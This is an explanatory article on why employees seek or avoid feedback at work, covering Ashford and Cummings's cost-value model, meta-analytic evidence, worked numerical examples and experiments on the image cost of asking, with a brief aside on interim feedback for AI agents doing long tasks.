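# Why employees seek feedback or avoid it: the cost-value model, its meta-analyses, and what it implies for AI agents

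## Feedback as something employees go and get

In workplace research, feedback is information about how well someone is meeting a goal. It concerns something the person has already done, and may come from a manager, a colleague, a customer or the work itself. Feedback seeking is a worker's deliberate effort to find out whether their work or behaviour is correct and adequate. The organisational researchers Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings introduced the idea in *Feedback as an individual resource* (1983). They proposed that employees seek feedback as well as receive it, and that they seek it when its expected value exceeds its expected costs, a claim known as the cost-value model. In *How are we doing after 30 years?*, Anseel, Beatty and colleagues (2015) called the model the dominant theory in the field and pooled the results of 69 articles to test it.

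### The older view

Before 1983 most researchers treated feedback as a management tool. A supervisor passed on the organisation's information about an employee's performance, and management hoped the employee's work would improve. Herd (1987), in *Managerial Feedback Seeking Behavior in Relation to Feedback Discrepancies, Source Attributes*, traces this view through research on training, performance appraisal, motivation and leadership. Writers in those fields valued feedback because it raised performance, and they believed it both directed employees' effort and motivated them to make it.

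Ilgen, Fisher and Taylor (1979) gave the best-known account of the employee's side of this exchange in *Consequences of individual feedback on behavior in organizations*. They observed that everyone agreed feedback was necessary for good performance, but few had looked at the psychology of the person who gets it. In their review, the recipient has to perceive the message, accept it and be willing to respond to it, and any of these steps can fail. Suppose a supervisor tells a salesperson that their calls run too long. The salesperson may think the remark is about one bad call, understand it but reject it because the supervisor has never listened in, or agree that the calls are long but decide that long calls win customers.

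The response to feedback therefore depends largely on who sends it and what it contains. *Feedback in organizations* (Kahmann and Mulder, 2011) lists the 1979 review's findings that employees respond more readily to a source they find credible or one with power over their rewards, and that they remember praise more accurately than criticism. In this older account, recipients do a good deal of interpreting. But the process starts when a message arrives, so the account offers little on employees who haven't been sent one.

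Many employees are in that position. Researchers have long urged supervisors to give feedback often, but Ashford and Northcraft (1992) point out in *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize* that supervisors seldom hold formal reviews more than once a year, and that people at every level are reluctant to give feedback informally. Someone whose project lasts three months may not get feedback on it until long after it has ended. Giving employees more feedback does not always help, either. Kahmann and Mulder cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi in which feedback improved people's work moderately on average but made it worse in more than 38% of the studies.

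### The change of 1983

Ashford and Cummings started from the employee's position. Some of the information around a person at work bears on how well they are meeting their goals, whether the employer set those goals or the employee holds them privately. A junior lawyer who wants to become a partner has a strong reason to learn what the partners think of them, whether or not the partners plan to tell them. Feedback is a resource for the lawyer as well as for the firm, and the lawyer can go and get it.

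Herd sets out the 1983 model as a loop. A goal directs a person's attention and gives them a motive to look for feedback, for instance to correct errors or to reduce uncertainty about where they stand. They choose how to look, then interpret what they find, and that interpretation may change the goal or how they look next time. Herd also connects the model to control theory, the branch of engineering behind the thermostat. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the set temperature and acts on the difference. An employee also needs feedback to tell whether there is a gap to close, but they may have to seek it out, whereas a thermostat gets its readings automatically.

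Joughin, Boud and colleagues (2020), in *What can higher education learn from feedback seeking behaviour in organisations?*, call this change a fundamental shift from formal processes that managers run to informal ones that employees control. Ashford, De Stobbeleir and Nujella (2016), in *To Seek or Not to Seek*, describe a smaller change, in which researchers who had concentrated on the annual review also began to consider the feedback people pick up in everyday dealings at work. The second account is safer because the annual review did not go away. The questions of 1979 also remain, since an employee who seeks out a judgement still has to understand it and decide whether to believe it.

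The new view did reveal behaviour that the old one largely left out. Herd surveyed 153 middle managers in a large government agency three months after a workshop where each had chosen their own development goals. The managers sought feedback on those goals from their subordinates as often as from their supervisors.

### What counts as feedback seeking

Most researchers use a definition from a 1986 paper by Ashford, quoted in *A Self-Determination Model of Feedback-Seeking Behavior in Organizations* (De Stobbeleir, 2006). It defines feedback seeking as a "conscious devotion of effort" to finding out whether one's behaviour is correct and good enough for reaching ends one values. This is a little wider than the 1983 wording, which covered only job performance. The definition excludes overhearing praise, which takes no effort, and looking up a fact, which doesn't tell people how well they have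 done.

Take a new analyst, two weeks into the job, with a half-finished report on why customers are cancelling their subscriptions. The analyst might put any of these questions to a manager:

- "Do you want last year's figures or this year's?" This seeks information.
- "How would you go about the section on prices?" This seeks advice.
- "Could you run this query for me?" This seeks help.
- "Here is the first half. Is it what you need?" This seeks feedback.

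Only the last question asks for a judgement on the analyst's own work. Lim, Tai and colleagues (2020), in *Soliciting resources from others*, note that researchers have studied these four kinds of asking separately, and argue for grouping them because in each case a person turns to someone else for help in reaching a goal. The grouping is reasonable, and real conversations do mix the four kinds. The manager who reads the half-finished report may well say that it is fine so far, add a missing fact and suggest a better chart. But keeping them separate helps explain why people hold back, because asking for a verdict on one's own draft may bring an unwelcome answer, while asking for last year's figures exposes very little.

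Ashford and Cummings also distinguished two kinds of information that employees seek. As Joughin and colleagues summarize it, referent information tells employees what the job requires, and appraisal information tells them whether they are meeting those requirements. The two often come from different sources. According to Kahmann and Mulder, a 1975 study by Martin Greller and David Herold found that employees learned about requirements more from their supervisors than from the task, and learned how well they were performing mostly from the task. The analyst can see without asking anyone that a column of percentages adds up to 130, but can't tell from the columns whether the report answers the question the manager had in mind.

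Anseel and colleagues applied the 1986 definition strictly in their meta-analysis. They excluded studies of advice seeking and help seeking, and kept studies of information seeking only if the information concerned the employee's own performance. They also excluded studies that measured intentions to seek feedback, because people who say they would ask often do not. They started with 115 articles and kept 69.

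### Asking and watching

People can seek feedback by inquiry or by monitoring. Inquiry means asking someone directly, as Ed Koch, the mayor of New York for most of the 1980s, famously did when he walked the streets asking citizens how he was doing. Monitoring means watching others and inferring from their behaviour how one is doing.

The analyst who hands over the half-finished report and asks whether it is on the right lines is using inquiry. The analyst could monitor instead of asking. Herd describes two forms of monitoring. In reflective appraisal, a person watches how others react to them, as when the analyst mentions an early finding in a meeting and notices whether the manager writes it down or reaches for a phone. In comparative appraisal, a person compares their own work with other people's, as when the analyst reads a colleague's last report and finds it half as long as their own.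 Monitoring spares the analyst an awkward question but leaves them guessing, since a manager who reaches for a phone may be bored by the finding or may have a sick child at home.

De Stobbeleir writes that feedback seeking varies in frequency, method (inquiry or monitoring), source, topic and timing, and that most studies have measured only frequency. Timing means the gap between doing something and seeking feedback on it. It matters a great deal for the analyst because a manager who sees half a report can redirect the rest, but can only accept a finished report or send it back.

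An AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a many-step task with little supervision, can end up in the same position as the analyst. If it misreads its instructions at the start, it may build hours of work on the mistake before anyone looks. Interim feedback, a judgement on unfinished work, could catch the error early, but someone has to interrupt their own work to give it.

### How to read a meta-analysis

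Much of the evidence on feedback seeking comes from questionnaires and from meta-analyses that pool many such studies. One example is Anseel and colleagues' result on the link between how much employees value feedback and how often they seek it.

Across the studies, the correlation between valuing feedback and seeking it averaged .36, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing how much someone values feedback would not help predict how often they seek it, and at 1 it would predict this exactly. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .36 means that about 62 of every 100 employees in the upper half for valuing feedback are also in the upper half for seeking it, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The correlation does not show whether people seek feedback because they value it, or come to value it because they have sought it and found it useful.

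Here k, the number of studies behind the average, is 8, and N, the number of people in them, is 1,517. Many averages in this field rest on three or four studies, so one or two more could change the result.

Questionnaires are also imperfect instruments. People misread an item or tick a box carelessly, and these random slips make the observed correlation weaker than the real one. Reliability is a measure, from 0 to 1, of how consistent a questionnaire's scores are. On average it was .85 for the measures of feedback seeking and .79 for the measures of its value. In the standard theory of measurement, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square roots of the two reliabilities, which here average .92 and .89. Dividing by them undoes the damage:

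.36 ÷ (.92 × .89) = .36 ÷ .82 = .44

The result is the corrected correlation, written ρ (rho). It estimates what the studies would have found with questionnaires free of random error, but it does not correct for other kinds of error. If the same employee fills in both questionnaires and tends to agree with any statement, both scores rise together, and the division magnifies that spurious part of the correlation along with the rest.

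Anseel and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of .39 to .49 for this result, the range in which the average correlation probably lies. This interval is probably too narrow. Its width matches a calculation that treats the 1,517 employees as one big sample, as though the eight studies differed only by chance. An interval based on how much the eight results actually differ would run from about .35 to .53. Both intervals are well above zero, but the difference could matter for weaker relationships.

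A correlation can also vary a lot between workplaces, which the average doesn't show. The credibility value is an estimated bound that 90% of the true correlations across settings should exceed (or fall below, when the relationship is negative). For valuing and seeking feedback it is .31, so the link should be clearly positive almost everywhere. When the credibility value and the average have opposite signs, the relationship may vanish or reverse in some workplaces, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

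Across 31 studies and 6,477 people, the correlation between inquiry (asking) and monitoring (watching) was .43, or .52 after correction. The confidence interval is tight, from .50 to .54, but the credibility value is only .19, so in some settings they are only weakly related. Two questionnaires about the same behaviour would correlate at close to 1 after correction. Employees who ask a lot tend to watch a lot, but a researcher who counts only an employee's questions knows rather little about how closely that employee watches.

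## How the cost-value calculation works

The analyst with the half-finished report can ask the manager for feedback, watch for signs of what the manager thinks, or keep working without doing either. Under the cost-value model, the choice depends on the value of the feedback to the analyst and the cost of getting it.

### What feedback is worth

Instrumental value is how useful feedback is for reaching a goal or correcting an error. It depends on whether the feedback could change what the person does next. If the report goes to the client in ten minutes whatever the manager thinks, the manager's opinion of the draft is much less valuable, though it may still help with the next report.

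Besides wanting to correct errors and reduce uncertainty, people value feedback because they want to feel competent in their surroundings and know how good they are, according to Herd's account of Ashford and Cummings. The uncertainty can be about how others judge the behaviour (what does the manager think of the draft?) or whether it serves the employee's goal (do good reports get anyone promoted here?).

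Uncertainty should raise the value of feedback, because someone who already knows the verdict gains nothing from hearing it. Anseel, Lievens and Levy (2007), in *A self-motives perspective on feedback-seeking behavior*, quote Ashford's 1985 remark that people who were completely certain of how others would evaluate them "would have no motive to seek feedback". A new job brings a lot of uncertainty, and early corrections also help for the longest time, since a bad habit that someone points out in the first week does not get repeated for a year. An important goal also raises the value of a correction. The same hint from the manager is worth more to the analyst if the report will decide whether their contract is renewed next month than if the job is routine.

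The value of feedback also depends on who gives it. Feedback from someone who doesn't know the work is unlikely to help an employee improve it, and the 2007 review cites several studies in which employees sought feedback more often from sources they found credible.

The managers in Herd's study mostly behaved as this account predicts. They sought more feedback on goals that they considered important, felt committed to and were uncertain about, and they went more often to supervisors and subordinates whom they found credible. At the workshop, each manager had seen how their self-ratings compared with ratings from their supervisor and subordinates. A wide gap suggests an error to correct, so the account predicts that managers with wide gaps would seek more feedback, but over the next three months they sought no more than managers with narrow gaps. Perhaps some of them didn't believe the other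 people's ratings.

### Effort, image, ego and inference

Effort cost is the time and work needed to obtain feedback. In Herd's summary of the model, asking takes more effort when the source is hard to reach, doesn't know the person's work, or would have to judge something complicated. An analyst whose manager is in another time zone and has never seen the data must write two pages of background before the question makes sense. Watching other people also takes effort, because the person has to pay attention to what they do and work out what it means. The managers in the 1987 study sought more feedback from subordinates who were readily available, as we would expect if effort discourages asking.

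Image cost, or face loss, is the risk that asking for feedback makes the seeker look insecure or incompetent. The analyst may worry that a manager who hears "Is this what you need?" will conclude that a better analyst would have known. This can happen even if the draft is excellent, because the bad impression comes from asking.

Employees weigh the cost they expect from seeking feedback, and they can be wrong about it. In Milner's (2000) *Impression Consequences of Seeking Job Performance Feedback*, 279 undergraduates rated simulated employees. Seeking feedback improved the impression an employee made, and the phrasing of the request also mattered. Students rating simulated employees may judge differently from managers rating real ones. But if the result holds at work, some people don't ask for feedback because they expect a cost that would not have occurred.

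Ego cost is the harm that bad news does to a person's self-image, even when nobody else is watching. Suppose the firm runs drafts through an anonymous review and the analyst can open the result alone at home. Nobody at work will think less of the analyst for looking, but a page of criticism will still hurt, so the analyst may leave the file unopened until Monday.

Inference cost is the risk that an employee who hasn't asked for feedback will misread indirect signs. An analyst who misreads a distracted manager, for example, may scrap a good draft. Asking directly removes most of this risk, but Herd points out that the seeker still has to judge the motives of the person answering. For example, "Looks great" may not mean much from a manager who hates confrontation.

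Herd's account of the 1983 paper lists three of these four costs: effort, face loss and inference. It discusses the fourth, the wish to protect one's ego, under motivation, as a reason people sometimes avoid feedback or take in only the pleasant parts. The model's own diagram does not include it among the motives. Twenty years later, in *Reflections on the looking glass*, Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle (2003) gave ego protection equal standing when they sorted two decades of research under three motives: an instrumental motive to achieve a goal, an ego-based motive to protect one's ego, and an image-based motive to enhance and protect one's image. Effort and inference are absent from this list because they are drawbacks of particular ways of getting feedback rather than motives. Treating ego protection as a cost alongside the original three is therefore a later, though natural, reading of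 the model.

Unlike costs, which by definition discourage asking, motives can also encourage it. De Stobbeleir labels two of the motives "defense and enhancement", one for the ego and one for the image. An analyst who knows the draft is superb may ask about it in front of the whole department so that everyone hears the answer. The 2007 review cites a study in which high performers sought more positive feedback to make a good impression. For these employees, the image cost is negative, so it should be counted as part of the value.

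### The decision as an inequality

Put together, the model amounts to a simple rule. A person uses a given method of seeking feedback when

V > E + I + G + N

Here V is the expected value of a clear and correct verdict, E is the effort cost, I the image cost, G the ego cost and N the inference cost. Each is an expectation formed before the person knows the verdict. The ego cost, for instance, is the chance of bad news multiplied by how much it would hurt. If both asking and watching pass the test, the person should choose whichever has the larger surplus of value over cost.

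The three situations below use invented numbers. In each, a clear verdict is worth 10 points to the analyst. Bad news would hurt the analyst's ego by 10 points if the manager said it aloud, and by 5 if the analyst only inferred it from the manager's manner. The chance of bad news is 20% in the first two situations and 80% in the third.

| Situation and method | Value | Effort | Image | Ego | Inference | Surplus |
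|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone with the manager: ask | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | +4 |
| Alone with the manager: watch | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | +2 |
| In a full meeting: ask | 10 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| In a full meeting: watch | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | +2 |
| Alone, bad news likely: ask | 10 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 | −2 |
| Alone, bad news likely: watch | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The analyst asks for feedback when alone with the manager. In a meeting, the image cost of asking rises from 2 to 7, so the analyst watches the manager's face for clues instead. When the draft has probably gone wrong, the analyst neither asks nor watches, even in private.

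That last outcome assumes that the value of feedback stays the same as the ego cost rises, which may be false. Feedback could do a lot to improve a draft that has probably gone wrong, so its value should rise too. If the value rose from 10 points to 13, asking would have a surplus of 1 and watching a surplus of 2, and the analyst would start watching again. The model alone does not determine whether people who expect bad news will seek more feedback or less, because that depends on whether the value or the ego cost grows faster.

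Expressing the value and the costs in a common unit is also a simplification, because nobody knows how much effort equals a given amount of embarrassment. Researchers can ask employees to rate the value and the costs separately and see whether each rating predicts how often they seek feedback, but that doesn't test whether employees add up the costs and compare the total with the value. The inequality is most useful for predicting whether employees will seek feedback more or less often when one term changes and the others stay the same.

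### From asking to watching

Asking for feedback mainly risks the seeker's image, while watching for cues mainly risks a wrong conclusion. A higher image cost should therefore reduce asking and have little effect on watching, except that some people who would have asked should watch instead. A higher inference cost should reduce watching and lead some people to ask instead. For example, an analyst whose new manager has an unreadable face may have to start asking.

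The prediction is about how the same employee behaves in different circumstances. It is compatible with the finding that people who ask more also tend to watch more, because that correlation compares different people, and an employee who values feedback highly has reason to do both often. Researchers have tested the prediction most directly by changing who is present when people have the chance to ask.

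The image cost of asking should also grow with time in a job, because people expect questions from a newcomer, but a question that sounds keen in the first month can sound worrying in the tenth. Callister, Kramer and Turban (1999), in *Feedback Seeking Following Career Transitions*, surveyed employees three times over a year after they had transferred to a new job. As the year went on, the employees asked their peers for feedback less but watched for it just as much. This is what we would expect if asking had become more embarrassing.

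The support is only partial, though. The transferees kept asking their supervisors as much as before, even though a supervisor's low opinion presumably does more harm than a peer's. A supervisor's verdict may be valuable enough to outweigh the embarrassment of asking. The transferees also didn't watch more to make up for asking their peers less. A gradual fall in uncertainty could have cancelled out an increase in watching, but the two effects would have had to be almost equal.

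### Ashford's field test

Ashford's 1986 paper, which supplied the standard definition of feedback seeking, was also an early field test of the model. Ashford measured how often employees asked for feedback, how often they watched for it, how much they valued it, how much they already received, how well they thought they were performing and how long they had been in the organisation. Herd summarises the results.

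The results supported the model's predictions about value. Employees who valued feedback more asked for it more and watched for it more. They also valued it more when their goals were important to them and when they felt uncertain.

Employees who believed they were performing badly sought more feedback, by both methods. This contradicts a simple version of ego cost, in which people avoid feedback when they expect bad news. In the worked example's terms, the value of a correction seems to have grown faster than the hurt. Employees who already received a lot of feedback also sought more, so receiving it did not remove their wish for it. Some workplaces may make it easy both to receive feedback and to seek it.

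The results for tenure are harder to interpret. Employees who had been in the organisation longer asked for feedback less and watched for it less. Ashford attributed this to image cost, because a veteran who asks how they are doing looks unsure of something they should know by now. That explains the drop in asking, but not the drop in watching very well, since watching carries little risk of embarrassment at any stage of a career and should have held steady or increased. Herd suggests instead that long-serving employees learn to judge their own work and need other people's signs less, which would account for both drops.

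However, Ashford found that employees who had been in their particular job longer valued feedback more. Although someone can be new to a job without being new to the organisation, this is the opposite of what one would expect if newcomers needed feedback most.

The most puzzling findings concern uncertainty. In the 1986 study, employees who were more uncertain valued feedback more, so they should also have sought it more. But the 2007 review by Anseel and colleagues lists that study, Ashford (1986), among three that found a significant negative correlation between uncertainty and seeking. Other studies found the opposite. Herd writes that Ashford and Cummings reported in 1985 that employees sought more feedback when they were unclear about what their role required and how their performance would be rewarded. The 2007 review cites a 1992 study by Donald Fedor and colleagues as evidence for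 both directions, presumably because it measured more than one kind of uncertainty or seeking.

The model can easily explain this result, because uncertainty may raise the costs of asking for feedback as well as the value. Employees who have no idea whether their work is any good have more reason to dread the answer, and asking reveals their uncertainty to everyone who hears the question. But this explanation could fit either result, so it doesn't test the model much. Two other explanations are more informative, and one of them starts from doubts about the model itself.

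### Whether people calculate, and what they want to hear

In the 2007 review's account of the model, employees consciously weigh value and cost before they act. Much of working life doesn't feel that deliberate. A person in a meeting may let the chance to ask a question pass out of habit or a vague unease.

The evidence that employees weigh costs against value is mostly indirect. Anseel and colleagues reviewed 40 empirical studies from 1985 to 2006. Twenty-two used the idea of a cost-value analysis, but only four measured how employees perceived the costs and the value. More often, researchers changed or measured some circumstance, saw feedback seeking rise or fall, and concluded that the motive they associated with that circumstance had caused the change.

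The four direct studies supported the model. In one of them, from 2000, Don VandeWalle and colleagues found that people who were keen to develop their abilities saw more value in feedback and sought it more often. Employees with considerate supervisors saw lower costs and also sought more feedback. These findings make it likely that people's circumstances affect what they do through their perceptions of value and cost. They do not show that anyone consciously compared the two, because a person can report that asking feels risky without having weighed the risk against a benefit. Without a conscious comparison, the inequality can still describe whether people tend to seek feedback or avoid it, but it does not explain how that tendency arises.

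A deeper objection is that people may want feedback that is pleasant or confirms what they already believe, whereas the basic model assumes they seek it because accurate information is useful. In a 1993 experiment that the review describes, Constantine Sedikides had participants choose questions to ask themselves to find out whether they had a particular trait. They chose more revealing questions when the trait was central and positive, as kindness might be, than when it was central and negative. Nobody else heard the answers and no job depended on them, so the study shows what people like to find out when little is at stake.

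Anseel and colleagues replied to this objection by widening the account of what people want. They borrowed a framework that Sedikides and Michael Strube had published in 1997, with four self-motives. Suppose the analyst believes that their writing is good and their statistics are weak, and has no idea about their charts. Each motive would send the analyst to the manager with a different question:

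- Self-assessment is the wish for an accurate picture of oneself. The analyst asks about the charts, where the answer is least certain.
- Self-improvement is the wish to get better. The analyst asks what would make the statistics stronger.
- Self-enhancement is the wish for a favourable picture of oneself. The analyst asks about the writing and hopes for praise.
- Self-verification is the wish to confirm what one already believes. The analyst asks whether the statistics are weak, and is oddly reassured to hear that they are.

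People can be motivated to confirm a low opinion of themselves. The review cites experiments by William Swann and colleagues in which people sought favourable feedback on qualities they thought they had and unfavourable feedback on qualities they thought they lacked. This motive makes sense because people can more easily predict how others will behave when those others share their self-image.

Of the four motives, only self-verification was new to research on feedback seeking. The other three rearrange motives that researchers already used. The instrumental motive splits into assessment and improvement, while the ego and image motives merge into self-enhancement, on the argument that both are about feeling good about oneself. That merger is a problem for the cost-value model because ego cost and image cost respond to different things. Closing the office door, for example, reduces image cost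 but not ego cost, and a single motive covering both would hide that difference.

The framework is useful mainly because it draws attention to what people ask about. A researcher who only counted the analyst's questions would miss how the four in the list differ. Onne Janssen and Jelle Prins examined the content of the feedback people sought in a survey of 170 medical residents at a Dutch university hospital. Residents who wanted to develop their competence sought more information that would help them improve and less that would flatter them.

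The reply does not settle whether people calculate consciously. In the combined model that the 2007 review proposes, the four motives still feed into a cost-value analysis, which then determines how people seek feedback. Counting more things as value also makes it easier to explain any behaviour after the event. If the analyst asks for criticism, the model can attribute it to self-improvement or self-verification, and it can attribute a request for praise to self-enhancement. The model makes a prediction only when researchers establish beforehand which motive is active, as Janssen and Prins did by measuring the residents' goals.

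Self-verification could explain the puzzle about uncertainty. People try harder to confirm a view of themselves when they are sure of it. If employees often seek feedback for this reason, confident employees will seek more of it than uncertain ones, as Ashford found in 1986.

### Uncertainty as a loop

The other explanation keeps the original model but adds change over time. Uncertainty leads people to ask for feedback, and the answers reduce their uncertainty, so they ask less. A survey that measures uncertainty and asking on a single day captures only one point in this cycle and may give a misleading impression of how it works.

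In an invented example, two newcomers each start a job with 100 points of uncertainty. One finds asking easy and asks one question a week for every 10 points of uncertainty. The other finds it embarrassing and asks one for every 20. Each answer removes 4 points. For both, more uncertainty always means more questions.

| Week | Bold newcomer: uncertainty | Bold newcomer: questions | Shy newcomer: uncertainty | Shy newcomer: questions |
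|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 80 | 4 |
| 3 | 36 | 3.6 | 64 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 22 | 2.2 | 51 | 2.6 |

A researcher who surveys the pair in week 2 finds that the more uncertain newcomer asks fewer questions, and might conclude that uncertainty discourages asking. In week 4 the same researcher would find that the more uncertain newcomer asks more questions, because the bold newcomer has by then learned so much that there is little left to ask about. The reversal comes later if people learn more slowly. If each answer removed 1 point of uncertainty instead of 4, it would not come until week 14.

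Vancouver, Tamanini and Yoder (2010), in *Using dynamic computational models to reconnect theory and research*, addressed this problem with a computational model, a set of rules that a computer runs forward in time to see what behaviour they produce. They modelled proactive socialisation, the theory that newcomers learn a job partly by seeking information themselves. Vancouver, Weinhardt and Wang (2024), in *Better Theory, Methods, and Practice Through Computational Modeling*, explain that this work revealed that the usual study designs could not test the theory properly, because researchers had not known to account for how fast the processes run when deciding how to collect their data.

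Surveying the same newcomers repeatedly may not solve this problem. The 2010 team also simulated a rival theory, and this second simulation produced the same pattern of results over time as the first. They then used both simulations to work out which study designs might distinguish the theories.

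## Experiments on the image and ego costs of asking

A survey can show that people who worry about looking weak ask for less feedback, but those people may differ from their colleagues in other ways too. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to be with an audience or alone, then counting how often each group asks. From 1990 onwards, researchers ran several experiments of this kind on image cost. Ego cost is harder to isolate because participants still have an opinion of themselves when no one is watching.

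### Asking in front of an audience

In *The preservation of self in everyday life*, Northcraft and Ashford (1990) had participants manage a stock portfolio. Some had to ask for feedback in public, by handing in a coloured card while other participants were present. Participants asked less often in public, but the difference was only marginally significant and may have been due to chance. Two years later, Ashford and Northcraft suggested three reasons for the weak effect. Handing in a card reveals little about a person, people who have never picked stocks may not mind looking unsure about them, and the others in the room were busy with their own portfolios.

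Their 1992 experiment used a task that students were more likely to care about. Each of 67 psychology students played a manager with 30 minutes to deal with ten office memos, seven of which called for a judgement about employees or about actions that would affect them. The student read a memo on a computer, picked a response from a short list, and could then request feedback or go on to the next memo. The feedback was a neutral paragraph on the implications of every response in the list, the same whichever one the student had picked.

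Some students worked in a cubicle where nobody could see their screen. The others sat in a large classroom with an observer about ten feet away on either side, and a ten-foot-wide projection screen displayed everything they did, including their requests for feedback. The observers could not see the feedback itself, which was printed for the student alone. The researchers told some of these students that the observers were there to work out what kind of person they were, and showed them the form the observers would fill in. They told the rest that the observers were not evaluating them, and that one was learning to run the study while the other was there in case the computer failed.

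Before the task, the researchers also showed each student the results of a supposedly typical earlier participant. Some students saw that this person had requested feedback on nine of the ten memos, and others saw a request on only one. A third group saw results that left out the number of requests. The table gives the average number of requests in each group, out of ten.

| Earlier participant's requests | Alone | Observers not judging | Observers judging | All settings |
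|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.75 | 2.80 | 1.50 | 2.67 |
| Not mentioned | 7.60 | 5.20 | 3.95 | 5.81 |
| Nine | 7.88 | 6.40 | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| All students | 6.50 | 4.80 | 3.80 | |

Students asked most often when they were alone and least often in front of observers who were judging them. The experiment isolates image cost unusually well because only the request was public. The feedback was equally private in every setting, so unwelcome feedback should have hurt about as much in the cubicle as in the classroom. However, a little of the difference may be effort cost, because students in the cubicles read their feedback on the screen, while those in the classroom had to get it from a printer.

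The difference between the two kinds of observer can't be due to the printer, but it is less certain. Ashford and Northcraft tested the predicted order of the three settings as a whole, not this step separately. Based on the spread of the students' scores, the standard error of a difference between two of these groups is about three-quarters of a request, so a gap of one request could easily be chance. The cover story also worked only partly, which would have narrowed any real gap. Among students with supposedly neutral observers, 46% still thought the observers were evaluating their performance, compared with 84% of those who were told so.

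Students' beliefs about how often others asked accounted for 26% of the variation in requests, compared with 13% for the audience. Most of the effect of these beliefs came from students who thought hardly anyone asked. They made fewer than half as many requests as students with no information, while those who thought nearly everyone asked made only slightly more.

Ashford and Northcraft expected that a norm of frequent asking would remove the effect of an audience, because observers learn nothing about a person from a request that everyone makes. But students who believed that nearly everyone asked still made 2.4 fewer requests in front of judging observers than alone, about the same drop as among students who believed that asking was rare. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the norm, since its nine groups averaged only seven students each.

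The reactions of the people present may affect asking more than a norm does. In two studies, Williams, Miller and colleagues (1999, *Increasing Feedback Seeking in Public Contexts*) varied how supportive the source of feedback was and how peers reacted. People asked substantially more often in public when the source was supportive and peers reacted favourably. An employee who knows that colleagues ask for feedback can still wonder what the manager thinks of them for asking, and can learn this from a friendly response.

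### Why the audience mattered

After the task, students in the 1992 experiment rated how nervous they had been about asking for feedback and how anxious they had been about the task. Students with observers reported more nervousness about asking, as expected if image cost explains these results, but no more anxiety about the task. This makes it unlikely that they skipped the feedback just to escape a stressful situation sooner.

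Ashford and Northcraft then tested whether nervousness explained the audience's effect. When they added the two ratings to their statistical model, the coefficient linking the setting to the number of requests shrank from −.25 to −.17 and was no longer significant. They concluded that nervousness explained the effect. But a coefficient can lose its significance without falling to zero, and the size of this drop suggests that nervousness explained only about a third of the effect. Even that share is uncertain, because students rated their nervousness afterwards, and someone who had just passed up feedback eight times might have inferred that they had been nervous.

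People high in public self-consciousness, the tendency to think about how one appears to others, did not cut back more than anyone else in front of the observers. This doesn't fit the image explanation so well, because they should be especially sensitive to image cost. Ashford and Northcraft suggested that the public setting was strong enough to affect everyone. The study was also small for detecting differences of this kind.

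The students couldn't seek feedback by monitoring, because there was nobody whose behaviour could tell them how they were doing. The experiment supports the prediction that image cost discourages asking, but it doesn't test whether people monitor more instead. *Effects of Feedback Seeking Behavior on Supervisor Perceptions* (Schneider, 2024) describes two studies that bear on this. In a 1996 study, newcomers who perceived higher social costs sought less feedback directly and more indirectly. In a 2003 study, people who experienced stereotype threat, the worry that others will judge them by a stereotype about their group, did more monitoring. Both results agree with the cost-value model, although people who perceive high social costs may differ in other ways from people who don't.

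### How managers judge someone who asks

The students acted as if asking would make them look bad. To find out whether it does, Ashford and Northcraft sent a short story to 480 non-academic managers at a small college, and 312 replied. Each manager imagined that a colleague, Bob, came to their office the day after presenting his project at a meeting. In half the stories, Bob asks for feedback on the presentation, and in the other half he asks for a copy of an article related to the project.

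The stories also varied in whether Bob was the manager's boss, co-worker or subordinate, whether he was new to the company, and whether his past performance was superior or "only average". The managers rated Bob's personal characteristics, such as his confidence and likability, and his potential to perform well and advance.

| Bob's record and the rating | Asked for an article | Asked for feedback |
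|---|---|---|
| Superior: personal characteristics | 5.24 | 5.71 |
| Superior: performance potential | 3.80 | 4.18 |
| Average: personal characteristics | 4.28 | 4.16 |
| Average: performance potential | 2.96 | 2.93 |

When Bob had a superior record, asking for feedback raised his rated potential by 0.38, about a third of the overall difference between having a superior record and an average one. When his record was average, asking made almost no difference. Chance could easily produce the decreases of 0.12 and 0.03 in a sample of this size, although Ashford and Northcraft describe these impressions as somewhat damaged.

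Bob's rank and length of service did not change how managers reacted to his request. This result fits poorly with Ashford's suggestion that long-serving employees ask for less feedback because of the image cost. They may fear a cost that doesn't exist, or they may ask less for some other reason.

Ashford and Northcraft argue that superior performers who avoid asking for feedback to protect their reputation commit a "fundamental feedback error". In terms of the cost-value model, they mistake an image benefit for an image cost, so they lose both the feedback and the better reputation that asking would have brought them.

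This conclusion is plausible, but it combines two studies of quite different situations. The students asked repeatedly, in front of strangers who had no record of past performance to judge them by. Bob asked once, in private, and the manager already knew how good he was. A direct test would compare what each person feared observers would think with what those observers actually thought.

The study also doesn't compare asking for feedback with staying at one's desk, because Bob always came to the door and asked for something. An employee deciding whether to speak up faces that choice. The study could understate the benefit of asking for feedback if requesting an article also makes a good impression, or overstate it if the request makes Bob look disorganised.

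Managers reading a story may also be more patient with a fictional Bob than with a real colleague who interrupts them when they are busy, and some may give the answer they think a good manager should give. But other methods have produced similar results. Ashford and Northcraft cite a 1989 experiment by James Farr and colleagues in which participants played supervisors and dealt with actual requests from a "subordinate". They judged subordinates who asked frequently to be more concerned and interested than those who asked rarely. Milner's undergraduates likewise formed a better impression of simulated employees who sought feedback. These studies make it fairly likely that people overestimate the image cost of an ordinary request, although none of them followed real employees and their own managers.

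### Asking often

Asking for feedback might look conscientious the first time but needy by the tenth. *How Is Feedback-Seeking Behavior Interpreted?* (De Stobbeleir, Ashford and Sully de Luque, 2008) adapted the story to test this with 319 current and former MBA students. In every version, the employee was the manager's subordinate and asked for comments on his presentation. The researchers varied his record, whether he often asked for feedback, and whether he asked about the presentation's strengths or its weaknesses.

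How often Robert asked made almost no difference to his average ratings. His record mattered far more. Having a superior record correlated at .62 with the manager's view of his potential. When his record was superior, participants were also slightly more likely to think he asked in order to perform better.

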